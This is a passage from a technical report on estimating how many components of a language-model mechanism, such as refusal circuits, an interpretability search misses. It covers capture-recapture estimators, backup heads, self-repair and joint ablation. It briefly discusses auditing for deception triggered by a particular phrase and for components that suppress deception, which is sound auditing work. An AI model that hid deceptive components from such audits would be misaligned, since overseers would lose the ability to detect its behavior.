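Suppose a mechanism has 100 heads, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Each of two searches finds an easy head 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time. On average, each search flags 55 heads, and 42.5 are on both lists. The estimated total is 55 × 55 / 42.5, or about 71. Together the searches have found 67.5 heads, so the estimate implies that fewer than four are missing, when 32.5 actually are. The estimate is too low because both searches tend to find the same heads, which can happen even if they use different prompts and share no information. If the second search had instead found every head with a 50% chance, it would have flagged 50 on average, the overlap would have been 27.5, and the estimate would have been 100.

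The same point can be put as a correction factor:

f0 = θ × (found only by the first) × (found only by the second) / (found by both)

Here θ is the odds ratio, which is the odds that the second search finds a component the first search found, divided by the odds that it finds one the first search missed. If the searches are independent, θ is 1, which gives the Lincoln–Petersen formula. In the example with easy and hard heads, θ is 8.8, so the number of heads both searches missed is 8.8 times the Lincoln–Petersen estimate.

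The auditor can't calculate θ without knowing f0, but can report the number of missing heads for several values of θ. With 6, 16 and 24 heads, that number is 4 if θ is 1, 8 if θ is 2, and 36 if θ is 9.

Theodoro could calculate θ because he knew the true number of actions. He compared his ordinary logs with a record of the system's final state and found a median θ of 1.04, with half of the test runs between 0.83 and 1.29. The two sources lost actions for quite different reasons, whereas two circuit searches probably miss parts of a mechanism for more similar reasons.

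Dependence can also be negative, which makes N too large. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an experiment that extracted citations by label and by name. An author normally cites a result one way or the other, so the overlap would have been small even if the two methods together had found every citation. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label also turned up by name, which made it look as if many were missing.

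In an extreme case, Chen and colleagues penalized their second search for overlapping with the first circuit, and the two circuits had only 96 edges in common. Lincoln–Petersen therefore gives a total of about 15,500 edges, almost half of those in GPT-2. Because the penalty reduced the overlap, this estimate is weak evidence of the mechanism's size.

### How much circuit-finding methods overlap

Many popular methods estimate a component's effect from a gradient, the slope of the model's output as the component's activation changes, instead of replacing the activation and running the model again. These methods give a component a low score if the output barely responds to small changes in its activation, even if a full replacement would change the output a lot. Some methods average the slope over several points to reduce this problem. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution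 and Pruning Framework* (2025) warns that plain attribution patching can miss critical interactions between components because it uses a linear approximation. A second gradient method is likely to miss much of what the first one missed.

The best direct comparison comes from a study of how language models grade text. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, traced circuits with two gradient-based methods and with ACDC, which tests each edge by intervening on it. The two gradient-based methods differ only in the rule for passing importance scores backward through the network. For circuits of 200 edges, the Jaccard overlap was:

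| Methods compared | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| The two gradient-based methods | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| First gradient-based method and ACDC | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Second gradient-based method and ACDC | 0.03 | 0.05 |

An auditor's estimate would depend heavily on the choice of second search. In Qwen, the circuits from two gradient-based methods have an overlap of 0.31, or about 95 shared edges, which gives a Lincoln–Petersen total of about 420. Replacing the second method with ACDC leaves about 12 shared edges and raises the total to roughly 3,400. Neither total is reliable. The first is probably too low because the gradient-based methods are so alike, and the second may be too high because this comparison used only ten pairs of prompts and ACDC may have flagged many false edges. The gap is smaller for whole heads and MLP blocks, and in Gemma the three overlaps are 0.37, 0.31 and 0.29.

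Makou and colleagues found that plain attribution patching overlapped with ACDC about as little as its refined version did, with an overlap of 0.25 in their largest model.

Overlap between lists is only indirect evidence of what both lists leave out. Measuring that directly requires a circuit whose members are already known. *CircuitKIT* (Seth et al., 2026) compares six methods on the name task in GPT-2 small, for which earlier work had identified 15 important heads. Three gradient-based methods recovered 9, 9 and 10 of the 15. All three concentrated on the same two kinds of head, so they probably missed many of the same heads.

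Of the other three methods, one recovered five heads, ACDC recovered two, and one recovered none. The paper attributes ACDC's result partly to forcing it into a fixed size. The method that recovered none still produced a circuit that reproduced the behavior well, but 12 of its top 15 components were MLP blocks. Comparing its list with a list of heads would give almost no overlap and therefore a very large estimate, mostly because the two methods picked out different kinds of component.

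Gradient-based methods don't always agree, either. Li and Subramani compared two methods much like Feldhus and colleagues' pair and found an overlap of only 0.23 between their circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task. Circuits that the first method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If the circuits were of equal size, an auditor who mistakenly treated the circuits for different tasks as repeated searches for one behavior would estimate that the searches had together found 92% of its components. The same calculation for the two methods on the same task would give 61%.

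A search procedure can create overlap that has nothing to do with the behavior. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a method could achieve perfect agreement between runs by always returning the same circuit. A tie-breaking rule can also create overlap. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports high overlap between sets of attention heads in which many heads had tied scores. When the researchers chose among the tied heads at random, the overlap fell to about 0.03.

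An auditor studying refusal should also run both searches on an unrelated behavior, such as addition. If the two refusal lists overlap no more than a refusal list does with an addition list, the overlap mostly reflects which components the method tends to pick for any behavior.

### Three or more searches

With three searches, some of the dependence becomes visible. Suppose searches A and B are gradient-based and search C intervenes on edges directly. In this invented example, 200 edges belong to the behavior, though the auditor doesn't know that:

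| | Found by C | Missed by C |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both A and B | 32 | 48 |
| Found by A only | 8 | 12 |
| Found by B only | 8 | 12 |
| Missed by both A and B | 32 | unknown |

Searches A and B each found 100 edges, with 80 in common, so the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is 125. That must be too low, because the three searches together have already found 152. Treating all three as independent gives an estimate of about 165, which is consistent with the 152 found but still too low.

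The usual remedy is a log-linear model, which describes the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms:

log(expected count) = u + u_A + u_B + u_C + u_AB + u_AC + u_BC + u_ABC

Each term applies only to edges found by every search in its subscript. For an edge that only A and B found, the sum is u + u_A + u_B + u_AB. For edges that no search found, only u remains, so e^u is the number of missing edges.

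The terms u_A, u_B and u_C allow the searches to find different numbers of edges. The two-letter terms represent dependence between pairs of searches. For example, u_AB is the log odds ratio between A and B among the edges C missed. Within that group, A and B tend to find the same edges if u_AB is positive, and are independent if it is zero. The three-letter term, u_ABC, allows the odds ratio between A and B to differ among the edges C found.

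The model has eight unknown terms, but the table has only seven known counts, so the auditor has to drop a term. The usual choice is u_ABC. This amounts to assuming that A and B are equally dependent whether or not C found the edge. Among the edges C found, their odds ratio is 32 × 32 / (8 × 8) = 16. Applying the same odds ratio to the edges C missed gives 48 × f0 / (12 × 12) = 16, so f0 is 48 and the total is 200. In general, the model without u_ABC gives

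f0 = (found by all three × A only × B only × C only) / (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)

The data can't show whether dropping u_ABC was justified. If the odds ratio between A and B among the edges C missed were 80 instead of 16, there would be 240 missing edges instead of 48, but the seven known counts would be the same. A fourth search wouldn't solve this, because it would add eight counts and eight terms. With any number of searches, the edges that none of them found can't be counted, so the full model always has one more term than the data can determine.

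For circuits, the assumption is doubtful because a weak effect can hide a component from every search at once. With three searches of the 50 easy and 50 hard heads, the formula gives 66 missing heads when the true number is about 26. That estimate is too high, whereas two searches of the same population gave one that was far too low. Theodoro simulated something similar by giving all three logs of a work session the same random loss rate. Even with a choice of two-letter terms, his log-linear model's 95% interval contained the true number of actions only 19% of the time. Small counts are also a problem because a zero in the denominator makes the formula undefined.

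A simpler model can work better if one search is of a different kind. On Theodoro's live test system, two of the logs passed through components that failed together. The interval estimated from those two logs alone contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average, out of roughly 330. His main model added the record of the system's final state and allowed for dependence only between the two logs, which gave the much better results described at the start.

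That model gives the same point estimate as merging the two dependent logs into one list and comparing it with the third source. An auditor can likewise merge the results of all gradient-based searches and compare them with those of a search that intervenes directly. In the invented table, A and B together found 120 edges, and C found 80, including 48 of those 120, so the estimate is 120 × 80 / 48 = 200. This estimate still depends on C being no worse at finding the edges that A and B missed than the ones they found.

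### A screen with a known answer

Tokunaga and colleagues' screen of mouse cells, described earlier, is a good test because biologists already knew the pathway. The screen could detect 22 of the pathway's genes. The researchers ran it on two cell lines, which yielded 71 and 44 mutations. They found 18 genes in each line, 16 of them in both, for a total of 20.

The estimates below are this report's own calculations from the researchers' list of mutations. Three genes had one mutation each and two had two each, so f1 = 3 and f2 = 2.

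| Method | Genes missing | Total | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson rule | 0.1 | 20.1 | 99.7% |
| Chapman | 0.24 | 20.24 | 98.8% |
| Lincoln–Petersen | 0.25 | 20.25 | 98.8% |
| Chao1, bias-corrected | 1 | 21 | 95% |
| Chao1, original | 2.25 | 22.25 | 90% |
| True answer | 2 | 22 | 91% |

The overlap method did little better than the Poisson rule. The 95% interval for Chapman's estimate ends at 21.3, below the true number. Since two genes were missing, the odds ratio is 16 × 2 / (2 × 2) = 8, about as high as in the example with easy and hard heads.

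The two cell lines were separate, but the same chemical caused the mutations in both, and it hit long genes more often than short ones. One of the missing genes, *Pigy*, has the shortest coding sequence of the 22, at 213 DNA letters, while the longest has 3,303. If a gene's chance of a mutation were exactly proportional to its length, the first cell line would have had a 47% chance of revealing *Pigy* and the second 32%, while both would almost certainly have revealed the longest gene. On the same assumption, the two cell lines would miss 1.3 genes on average, but Lincoln–Petersen would estimate about 0.4, so its low estimate was to be expected. The other missing gene, *Mpdu1*, is longer and would have had only a 3% chance of being missed in both, so length alone doesn't explain its absence well.

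Chao's original formula came very close, partly by luck. One more mutation in any of the three genes that had only one would have lowered its estimate to 20.7. Tokunaga and colleagues also tried predicting the total by simulating mutations in genes of realistic lengths. Their data best fitted the curve for 20 genes, but they had drawn curves only for multiples of ten. They calculated that finding all 22 genes would take about 400 mutants.

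None of these estimates includes the three pathway genes whose loss has too weak an effect to protect a cell from the toxin. How strong the effect must be depends on the test. Tokunaga and colleagues cite another screen that used half as much toxin and found at least four more genes that affect a cell's sensitivity to it, although those genes don't act directly in the pathway.

The researchers also excluded a gene called *Piga* because they had given the first cell line extra copies of it, so that a single mutation would not disable it. They did this because *Piga* is so easy to hit that it accounted for 54% of the mutant clones in the second cell line. Counting it as a miss for the first cell line would have treated a gene the researchers had kept the screen from finding as one the screen had failed to find. Circuit searches need the same care when one method cannot examine a type of component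 at all.

### Reviewers who look for software faults

Software engineers have used overlap this way since 1992. Several reviewers read the same document separately, and each lists the faults they find. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* recounts how Eick and colleagues treated each list as a catch and applied the method to 13 reviews of software requirements and designs. Nobody knew how many faults those documents contained, so the estimates couldn't be checked for accuracy.

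In his summary of the later work on inspections, Theodoro says that the method breaks down when reviewers are not independent. He also notes that the classical estimates are too low when some items are easier to find than others.

More reviewers help, because the counts begin to separate the easy faults from the hard ones. The number needed depends on how unequal the faults are. The following table uses the average counts for the population of 50 easy and 50 hard items, and estimates the total with Chao2, the version of Chao's formula for repeated runs. (With two lists of equal length, Chao2 gives the same answer as Lincoln–Petersen.)

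| Searches or reviewers | Found | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 71 | 100 |
| 3 | 74 | 83 | 100 |
| 4 | 80 | 95 | 100 |
| 5 | 84 | 99 | 100 |

By the fifth search, nearly all the easy items have turned up three or more times, so almost all the singletons and doubletons are hard items. Their counts therefore give a good estimate of how many hard items are still missing. This works only because the population has no third, even harder group. If it also contained 50 items that each search had a 1% chance of finding, five searches would give an estimate of 106 when the true total was 150.

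A count of missing faults may also be the wrong basis for a decision. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, argue that ten faults behind an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. They propose estimating the chance that a user meets an unknown fault from the share of fault reports that are singletons. That chance is the missing mass from the previous section, with users' activity as the search. An auditor could estimate it this way only with prompts that resemble real use.

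Researchers have recently tried the overlap method with AI reviewers. Theodoro mentions one project that used it to estimate how complete a language model's security audit was, treating each angle of the audit as a separate search. In another project, several language models looked for wrong labels in a dataset. The intervals for the total number of errors were valid but too wide to be more useful than a count of the errors found.

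## Components that tests of one part at a time cannot detect

The estimates in the last two sections leave out any component whose capture probability is zero, and more runs don't fix this. The probability can easily be zero when another part of the network does the same job, because removing either one alone doesn't change the behavior.

### When either of two parts is enough

Suppose heads A and B each signal that a request is harmful, and one signal is enough to make the model refuse. Ablating either head alone has no effect because the other still sends the signal, but ablating both stops the refusals. A search that tests one head at a time will miss both, whatever the prompts, seed or threshold. After 100 such runs, an auditor might have no singletons left and call the search complete, even though it missed the two heads most responsible for refusal.

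Geneticists have this problem with duplicate genes. An organism that loses one copy of a gene may stay healthy because the other copy still works, so a screen that breaks one gene at a time finds neither. Geneticists also make double mutants, which lack two genes, and look for pairs whose joint loss does much more harm than expected from the separate losses. If the organism survives either loss but not both, they call the pair synthetic lethal.

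The screen of magnetic bacteria produced some multi-gene mutants by accident. Rahn-Lee and colleagues report that about 90% of their mutants had lost an entire 82,000-letter stretch of DNA containing the magnetosome genes, and three others had lost part of it. In one of those three, as described earlier, restoring *tauE* brought back little of the magnetism. The missing DNA may contain one more necessary gene that the screen hadn't hit yet. It could also contain two genes that substitute for each other, in which case no number of single-gene mutants would have revealed them.

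Better scoring doesn't solve the problem for circuits. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that an idle backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and zero effect when ablated alone. No score based on those three measurements in the intact model can then distinguish the two components. Ablating the backup has an effect only after the main component is removed.

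The definition of a component recommended earlier excludes A and B because it relies on testing each head with the rest of the model intact. An auditor who wants to count them needs a wider definition. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used a suitable one to check that every head in its circuit belonged there. Under this definition, a head counts if it matters after some set of other heads is removed, so A counts because it matters once B is removed. However, the number of sets to try is enormous.

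### Backup heads in language models

Wang and colleagues also found the best-known backups, in GPT-2 small's circuit for the name task. Three heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Removing all three at once reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%. They repeated the search with those heads removed and found eight backup heads. Four closely resembled the originals, but the other four behaved differently, including one that mostly copied the wrong name.

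The model's MLP blocks gave a similar result. Removing any one of the 11 blocks after the first left the model able to do the task, but removing all 11 together made it fail. Someone testing one block at a time would have ruled out all 11.

Using somewhat different measurements, Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers lowered the margin by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

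The backups contributed 0.57 before the researchers removed anything, so they weren't completely idle, but scores from the intact model ranked them poorly. The best attribution method tested placed a real backup above a randomly chosen other head 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many real backups therefore probably have a low but nonzero capture probability, and a few might eventually turn up as singletons.

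Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors redundancy. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate even in models trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for this compensation, known as self-repair, on ordinary text in several families of models (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*). They compared each head's direct contribution to the correct next token's logit with how much that logit fell when they replaced the head's output. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. Many heads in later layers were partly repaired, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded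 the head's direct contribution, and the model did better without the head.

Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of this compensation to layer normalization rather than to backup components. Layer normalization rescales the residual stream before the model computes its output. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left.

Partial repair is enough to cause misses. With a threshold of 0.5 logits, a search misses a head that contributes 0.6 if the model repairs a quarter of the loss, because the measured effect falls to 0.45.

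Some evidence suggests that the problem is smaller in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models. When ablation had removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the 410-million-parameter model made up the whole loss and ended with a margin 0.05 logits higher than before, while the 12-billion-parameter model still had a loss of 0.38 logits. If refusal follows the same pattern, testing one part at a time will work better on large models than the GPT-2 results suggest. However, the study covers one simple task, and some backup heads still reduced the damage at every size.

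Much of the repair came from heads that normally work against the right answer. Removing ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair. Other components supplied 0.51 by contributing more, opposing heads supplied 0.32 by subtracting less, and normalization supplied the rest. Opposing heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smallest Pythia model and 0.2 in the largest, so a reduction in their subtraction could repair much less in the largest.

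Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They asked four models of seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true, and identified one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They then varied the strength λ of those neurons' signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). The contribution E of a later part of the network roughly followed a straight line:

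E = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a part a counterweight if its γ is negative, meaning it contributes more as the signal weakens. Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name circuit also followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

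On this account, the later part already responds to the component before ablation, and ablating the component changes the later part's input rather than switching it on. That would help an auditor, because a search can detect the effect of a part that opposes the behavior in the intact model.

But the formula also allows a part to be undetectable. In the intact model λ is 1, so the part contributes own + γ. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, it contributes nothing until the signal disappears, and then it contributes 0.5 logits. Ablating it in the intact model would have no effect, as with an idle backup. It is unclear how general the account is, since Ahmad and colleagues mainly studied one task and chose candidates whose weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth.

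### Rare inputs, opposing parts and small effects

A component can also have a capture probability of zero because the audit never uses an input that activates it. If a component is active on a fraction a of all prompts, the chance that none of n randomly chosen prompts activates it is (1 − a)^n. For a component active on one prompt in 1,000, a pool of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of containing no prompt that activates it. Repeated runs on samples from such a pool can't detect the component.

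A test may miss a component even when one of its prompts triggers the component. If the component has an effect of 5 logits on one of 500 prompts and none on the rest, its average effect is 0.01 logits, far below any sensible threshold. An auditor looking for rare behavior, such as deception triggered by a particular phrase, should therefore also record each component's largest effect on any single prompt and retest the components for which it is unusually large.

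Wang and colleagues' name circuit shows that a narrow set of prompts can miss part of what a component does. Their test sentences mentioned the right name only once. When they added a sentence that mentioned it again, such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. Some of the attention heads that normally help the model avoid the repeated name also attended to the new mention, a behavior their analysis hadn't covered.

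Exhaustive searches have this weakness too. The 543 features that Kendiukhov left out when tracing the cell-biology model were active less than 0.1% of the time, and all his cells came from one laboratory line. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) recommends searching with more diverse data and then testing the results on data that differ in controlled ways.

A search that looks for effects in only one direction misses components that oppose the behavior. For example, the earlier definition of a refusal head counts a head only if replacing its output lowers the refusal margin, which excludes any head that makes refusal less likely, however strong its effect. The auditor can fix this by counting changes in either direction and listing the two kinds separately. In an audit for deception, the components that suppress deception should have their own list because later training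 might weaken them.

A component in a network can affect a second component that affects the answer, and still have no overall effect on the answer. Mueller illustrates this with a boulder that rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

Mueller gives an example from a small Pythia model that continues numbered lists. An earlier search had found a feature for "what comes next" but nothing that fed into it. Mueller then searched for whatever changed that feature, instead of whatever changed the answer, and found a chain of features. Some detected individual numbers, later ones detected lists of numbers, and still later ones detected increasing lists. An auditor can run the same kind of search for each important component already found, but the set of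 components will grow quickly and some of the additions will have little to do with the behavior.

Finally, a behavior can depend on many parts with small effects. If 100 heads each add 0.05 logits to the refusal margin, together they add 5 logits, but a search that keeps only heads with individual effects above 0.5 logits would exclude all of them. Lowering the threshold helps only if the individual effects are large enough to distinguish from noise. Ablating the 100 heads together would show their combined effect.

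### Removing several parts at once

The obvious remedy is to ablate components in combination. A simple way is to switch off each of the other components at random with probability q, then compare the behavior with and without the component of interest. If that component has k backups, any one of which can replace it, its effect appears only when all k are off, which happens with probability q^k.

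| Number of backups | Chance per test, q = 0.5 | Chance per test, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10 billion |

The last row isn't far-fetched, since each name mover in GPT-2 has two other name movers and eight backups that can do some of its work. (Their substitution is only partial, so an effect would begin to show before all ten were off.)

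The table makes q = 0.5 look much better, but switching off half of the network usually destroys the behavior. If the behavior also needs s parts that have no backup, a test is informative only when all of those are still on, so the chance becomes

q^k × (1 − q)^s

With one backup and ten indispensable parts, this is 0.05% for q = 0.5 and 3.5% for q = 0.1. The best value of q is k / (k + s), which is 9% in this case. Indispensable parts are the easiest to find with ordinary tests, so the auditor can find them first, leave them on throughout, and then use a much higher q for everything else.

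Random joint ablation gives hidden components a capture probability above zero, so they can appear as singletons and the estimators can account for them. But with q = 0.1, a component with one backup is 100 times as easy to detect as a component with three, so Chao's formula will still tend to give much too low an estimate.

When an auditor tests a particular pair, the useful figure is the effect of removing both parts divided by the sum of their separate effects. These idealized cases show what to expect:

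| How the two parts work | Removing A | Removing B | Removing both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds its own share | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The behavior needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | No finite value |
| Each can mostly replace the other | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.5 |

In the cell-biology model, Kendiukhov found that this ratio was 0.74 for pairs of features from the same biological pathway and 0.59 for triples. Once two features in a triple were off, removing the third added almost nothing. He describes the model as massively redundant, and the features' effects certainly overlap, but features that back each other up would push the ratio above 1. Only seven of 5,000 combined effects on later features were larger than the sum of the separate effects.

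A ratio below 1 can also mean that features work in a chain, each passing information to the next. This is plausible here because each triple combined features from different layers. Eight triples are too few to show whether backups exist elsewhere in the model.

Joint ablation can also damage the model more generally. Makou and colleagues cite evidence that the name task and an unrelated task about colored objects share about 78% of their most important heads in GPT-2 Medium. If a model stops refusing after 50 heads are removed, it may just have lost the ability to interpret requests. The auditor should check the model's performance on unrelated text and compare the result with that of removing other sets of 50 heads from similar layers.

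Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical. Kendiukhov's 4,065 features form about 8.3 million pairs and 11 billion triples. At the speed of his single ablations, testing the pairs would take about four years on one laptop, and testing the triples about 5,600 years. With 1,000 laptops, the pairs would take a day and a half, but the triples would still take more than five years.

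Testing every pair of heads is more manageable. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs and Qwen3-4B has 662,976, so testing them all on 500 prompts would take about 5 million passes through the first model and 331 million through the second. This would catch heads with one backup but miss heads with two or more equally good ones.

### Searching again after removing what was found

If the auditor already knows the main components, there's no need to try every combination. Gong and colleagues measure a candidate's effect twice, first in the intact model and then with the main components removed:

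growth = effect with the main components removed − effect in the intact model

A backup has a large growth score because it matters much more once the main components are gone. A part scores about zero if it is irrelevant or if it matters equally with and without the main components. Computing the scores takes two tests per candidate, plus two reference tests that all the candidates share.

When the researchers removed the three name movers, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the rate fell to 40%, so the method wasn't just picking heads that matter in any damaged model.

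They then removed the name movers and held the eight highest-ranked heads at their original outputs, which kept those heads from compensating. The margin fell by another 0.90. Doing the same to the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had listed lowered it by only 0.57. Some heads outside that list therefore probably compensate too, so the list seems to be incomplete even though the name circuit is among the most closely studied in any language model.

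The support is weaker elsewhere. The growth scores agreed with direct measurements of repair in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of heads in GPT-2, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also can't start until the auditor has found a main component to remove. If two heads substitute for each other perfectly, as A and B do, ordinary tests find neither.

It is difficult to choose how much to remove. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits that distinguish living from nonliving things. After removing every connection in each circuit, the researchers ran the same search on the rest of the model and found almost nothing that worked in any of the four models. They take this as evidence against a compact backup circuit, but acknowledge that a backup could be spread over many connections or appear only with different data or a different search objective.

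The search may also have found so little because the backup shares some parts with the main circuit, as the two GPT-2 circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* did. Removing the whole main circuit would then disable those parts of the backup too. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers after removing only the heads at the last step, which left the shared earlier steps intact. It's therefore better to remove one stage of the mechanism at a time, or to penalize the reuse of components instead of forbidding it.

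But searching again with the components already found turned off can also miss components that an ordinary search would find. In Kendiukhov's triples of features, turning off the third had almost no further effect once the first two were off. An auditor who turned off two such features and then searched again could easily miss the third, even if it had a large effect on its own. The list of components should include whatever either search finds.

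Another remedy is to reverse the usual test. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ordinary ablation, which starts with a clean prompt and corrupts one part, from the reverse, which starts with a corrupted prompt and restores one part's clean value. When either of two parts is enough to produce the behavior, restoring either one brings it back, so the reverse test finds both. Ordinary ablation is still needed to find two parts that the behavior requires together, because restoring only one of them does nothing.

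The researchers combined the two tests on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing the resulting circuits damaged performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by ordinary ablation, which is what we would expect if the combined search had found more of the interchangeable parts. The combined test takes little more computation than the ordinary one. However, it should work only when both interchangeable parts are active in the intact model, because an idle backup has no useful clean value to restore.

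Searches that delete parts one after another, such as ACDC, offer an option that needs less compute. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out that when either of two parts is enough, such a search deletes the first one it tests and keeps the second, so the result depends on the order. An auditor can use this by shuffling the order in every run. Among k + 1 interchangeable parts, the search keeps only the last one it tests, so each part has a 1/(k + 1) chance of being kept.

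With one backup, the capture probability is 50%, and ten runs would miss a given part only about once in 1,000 times. With ten backups, it is 9%, and ten runs would miss a given part 39% of the time. That is still much better than zero, and the parts would appear in the auditor's table as ordinary singletons and doubletons. Nobody seems to have tried this to estimate how many components are missing.

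### Why exhaustive search is so hard

A cleverer algorithm might in principle find every circuit without testing every combination. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) investigates whether such an algorithm could exist. In one of the simplest problems it covers, the algorithm is given a network, a single input and a maximum size. It must either find a set of neurons, no larger than that size, that can on its own produce the network's output for that input, or report that no such set exists.

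Even this problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Some other versions are harder still. Limiting the number of layers doesn't remove the difficulty in general, and many versions are hard even to approximate.

These results are for multilayer perceptrons, simpler networks that also serve as the MLP blocks inside transformers. They concern the worst case, so a search may still do well on a particular trained model. But an auditor can't count on a general method that is both fast and certain to find the smallest circuit, let alone every alternative circuit.

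Adolfi and colleagues did find some easier problems. One is to find a set of neurons that reproduces the behavior but is known to fail if one particular neuron is removed. Any number of the other neurons may be unnecessary. An algorithm can find such a set quickly, and the auditor then knows one neuron that this circuit needs. The full network may still produce the behavior without that neuron by using another circuit.

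## Setting an upper limit on what was missed

An auditor can't use the hit counts from repeated runs to guarantee that a search has missed no more than, say, 20% of the components. Suppose 20 runs have found 30 neurons, most of them many times, but the behavior involves another 1,000 neurons that each have only a one-in-100,000 chance of being flagged in a given run. About 82% of the time, all 20 runs would miss all 1,000, and the hit counts would look the same as if those neurons didn't exist. The same is true of 100,000 neurons if the chance is one in ten million. Chao's formula gives only a minimum, so it is consistent with any of these totals.

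An upper limit has to come from an assumption about how hard the missing components are to find, or from a different kind of test.

### Different totals, same hit counts

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would determine it. Huggins (2001), in *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments*, concluded that population size isn't identifiable when some animals are easier to catch than others, unless the researcher imposes further conditions. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that the problem arises even among reasonable models, which can predict almost the same observations from very different population sizes. Even a very large sample won't distinguish between such models.

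Ecologists often reply that nobody can count animals that are impossible to catch, and that the estimate covers the rest. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, gives three pairs of populations for which this reply fails, because every animal has some chance of capture:

| Days of trapping | How capture probability varies between animals | Missing for every 100 found |
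|---|---|---|
| 6 | Evenly spread from 0.009 to 0.76 | 22 |
| 6 | 0.16, 0.45 or 0.69 | 15 |
| 5 | Logit-normal curve | 83 |
| 5 | Beta curve | 156 |
| 9 | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 11 |
| 9 | Wavy curve with a tall peak near 0 | 19 |

The two six-day populations produce exactly the same expected proportions of animals caught once, twice and so on. So do the two nine-day populations, which would also match over any smaller number of days. The two five-day populations differ by about a tenth of a percentage point, which only a very large sample could detect. For the five-day pair, Chao's formula gives a minimum of about 25 missing animals, which is correct but doesn't help much in choosing between 83 and 156.

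Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied that population size is identifiable within certain families of curves. Link had already granted this for beta curves, but pointed out that researchers seldom have grounds for preferring one family to another. An auditor has even fewer grounds, since no theory predicts how capture probabilities vary between attention heads. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, studied estimation without choosing a family. With one standard method, the estimated fraction missed converges to the highest lower bound that the data can support, so collecting more data improves the bound but doesn't determine the total. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) continues the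 search for a believable assumption, with examples that include counts of war casualties and victims of modern slavery.

Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, recommend estimating the size of the "observable population" instead of the total. This population includes only members with more than some chance α of appearing in at least one sample. If capture chances are evenly spread between 0 and 1, a natural estimate of the total has an infinite expected squared error, even when the researcher knows the capture chance of every member found. For an observable population of size N_α, the expected squared error is at most N_α (1/α − 1). With 100 observable members, the typical error is therefore no more than 10 if α is 0.5 and 44 if α is 0.05.

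An auditor could follow this advice by estimating how many components have at least a 50% chance of being found at least once in 20 runs, which means a capture probability of about 3.4% or more per run. This quantity is clearly defined, but it excludes the components that are hardest to find.

### Assuming a minimum capture probability

Suppose every component that belongs to the behavior has a capture probability of at least p. After t independent runs,

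expected fraction missed ≤ (1 − p)^t

| Minimum capture probability | Most that 20 runs should miss | Runs needed to reduce this to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About one in a million | 5 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 59 |
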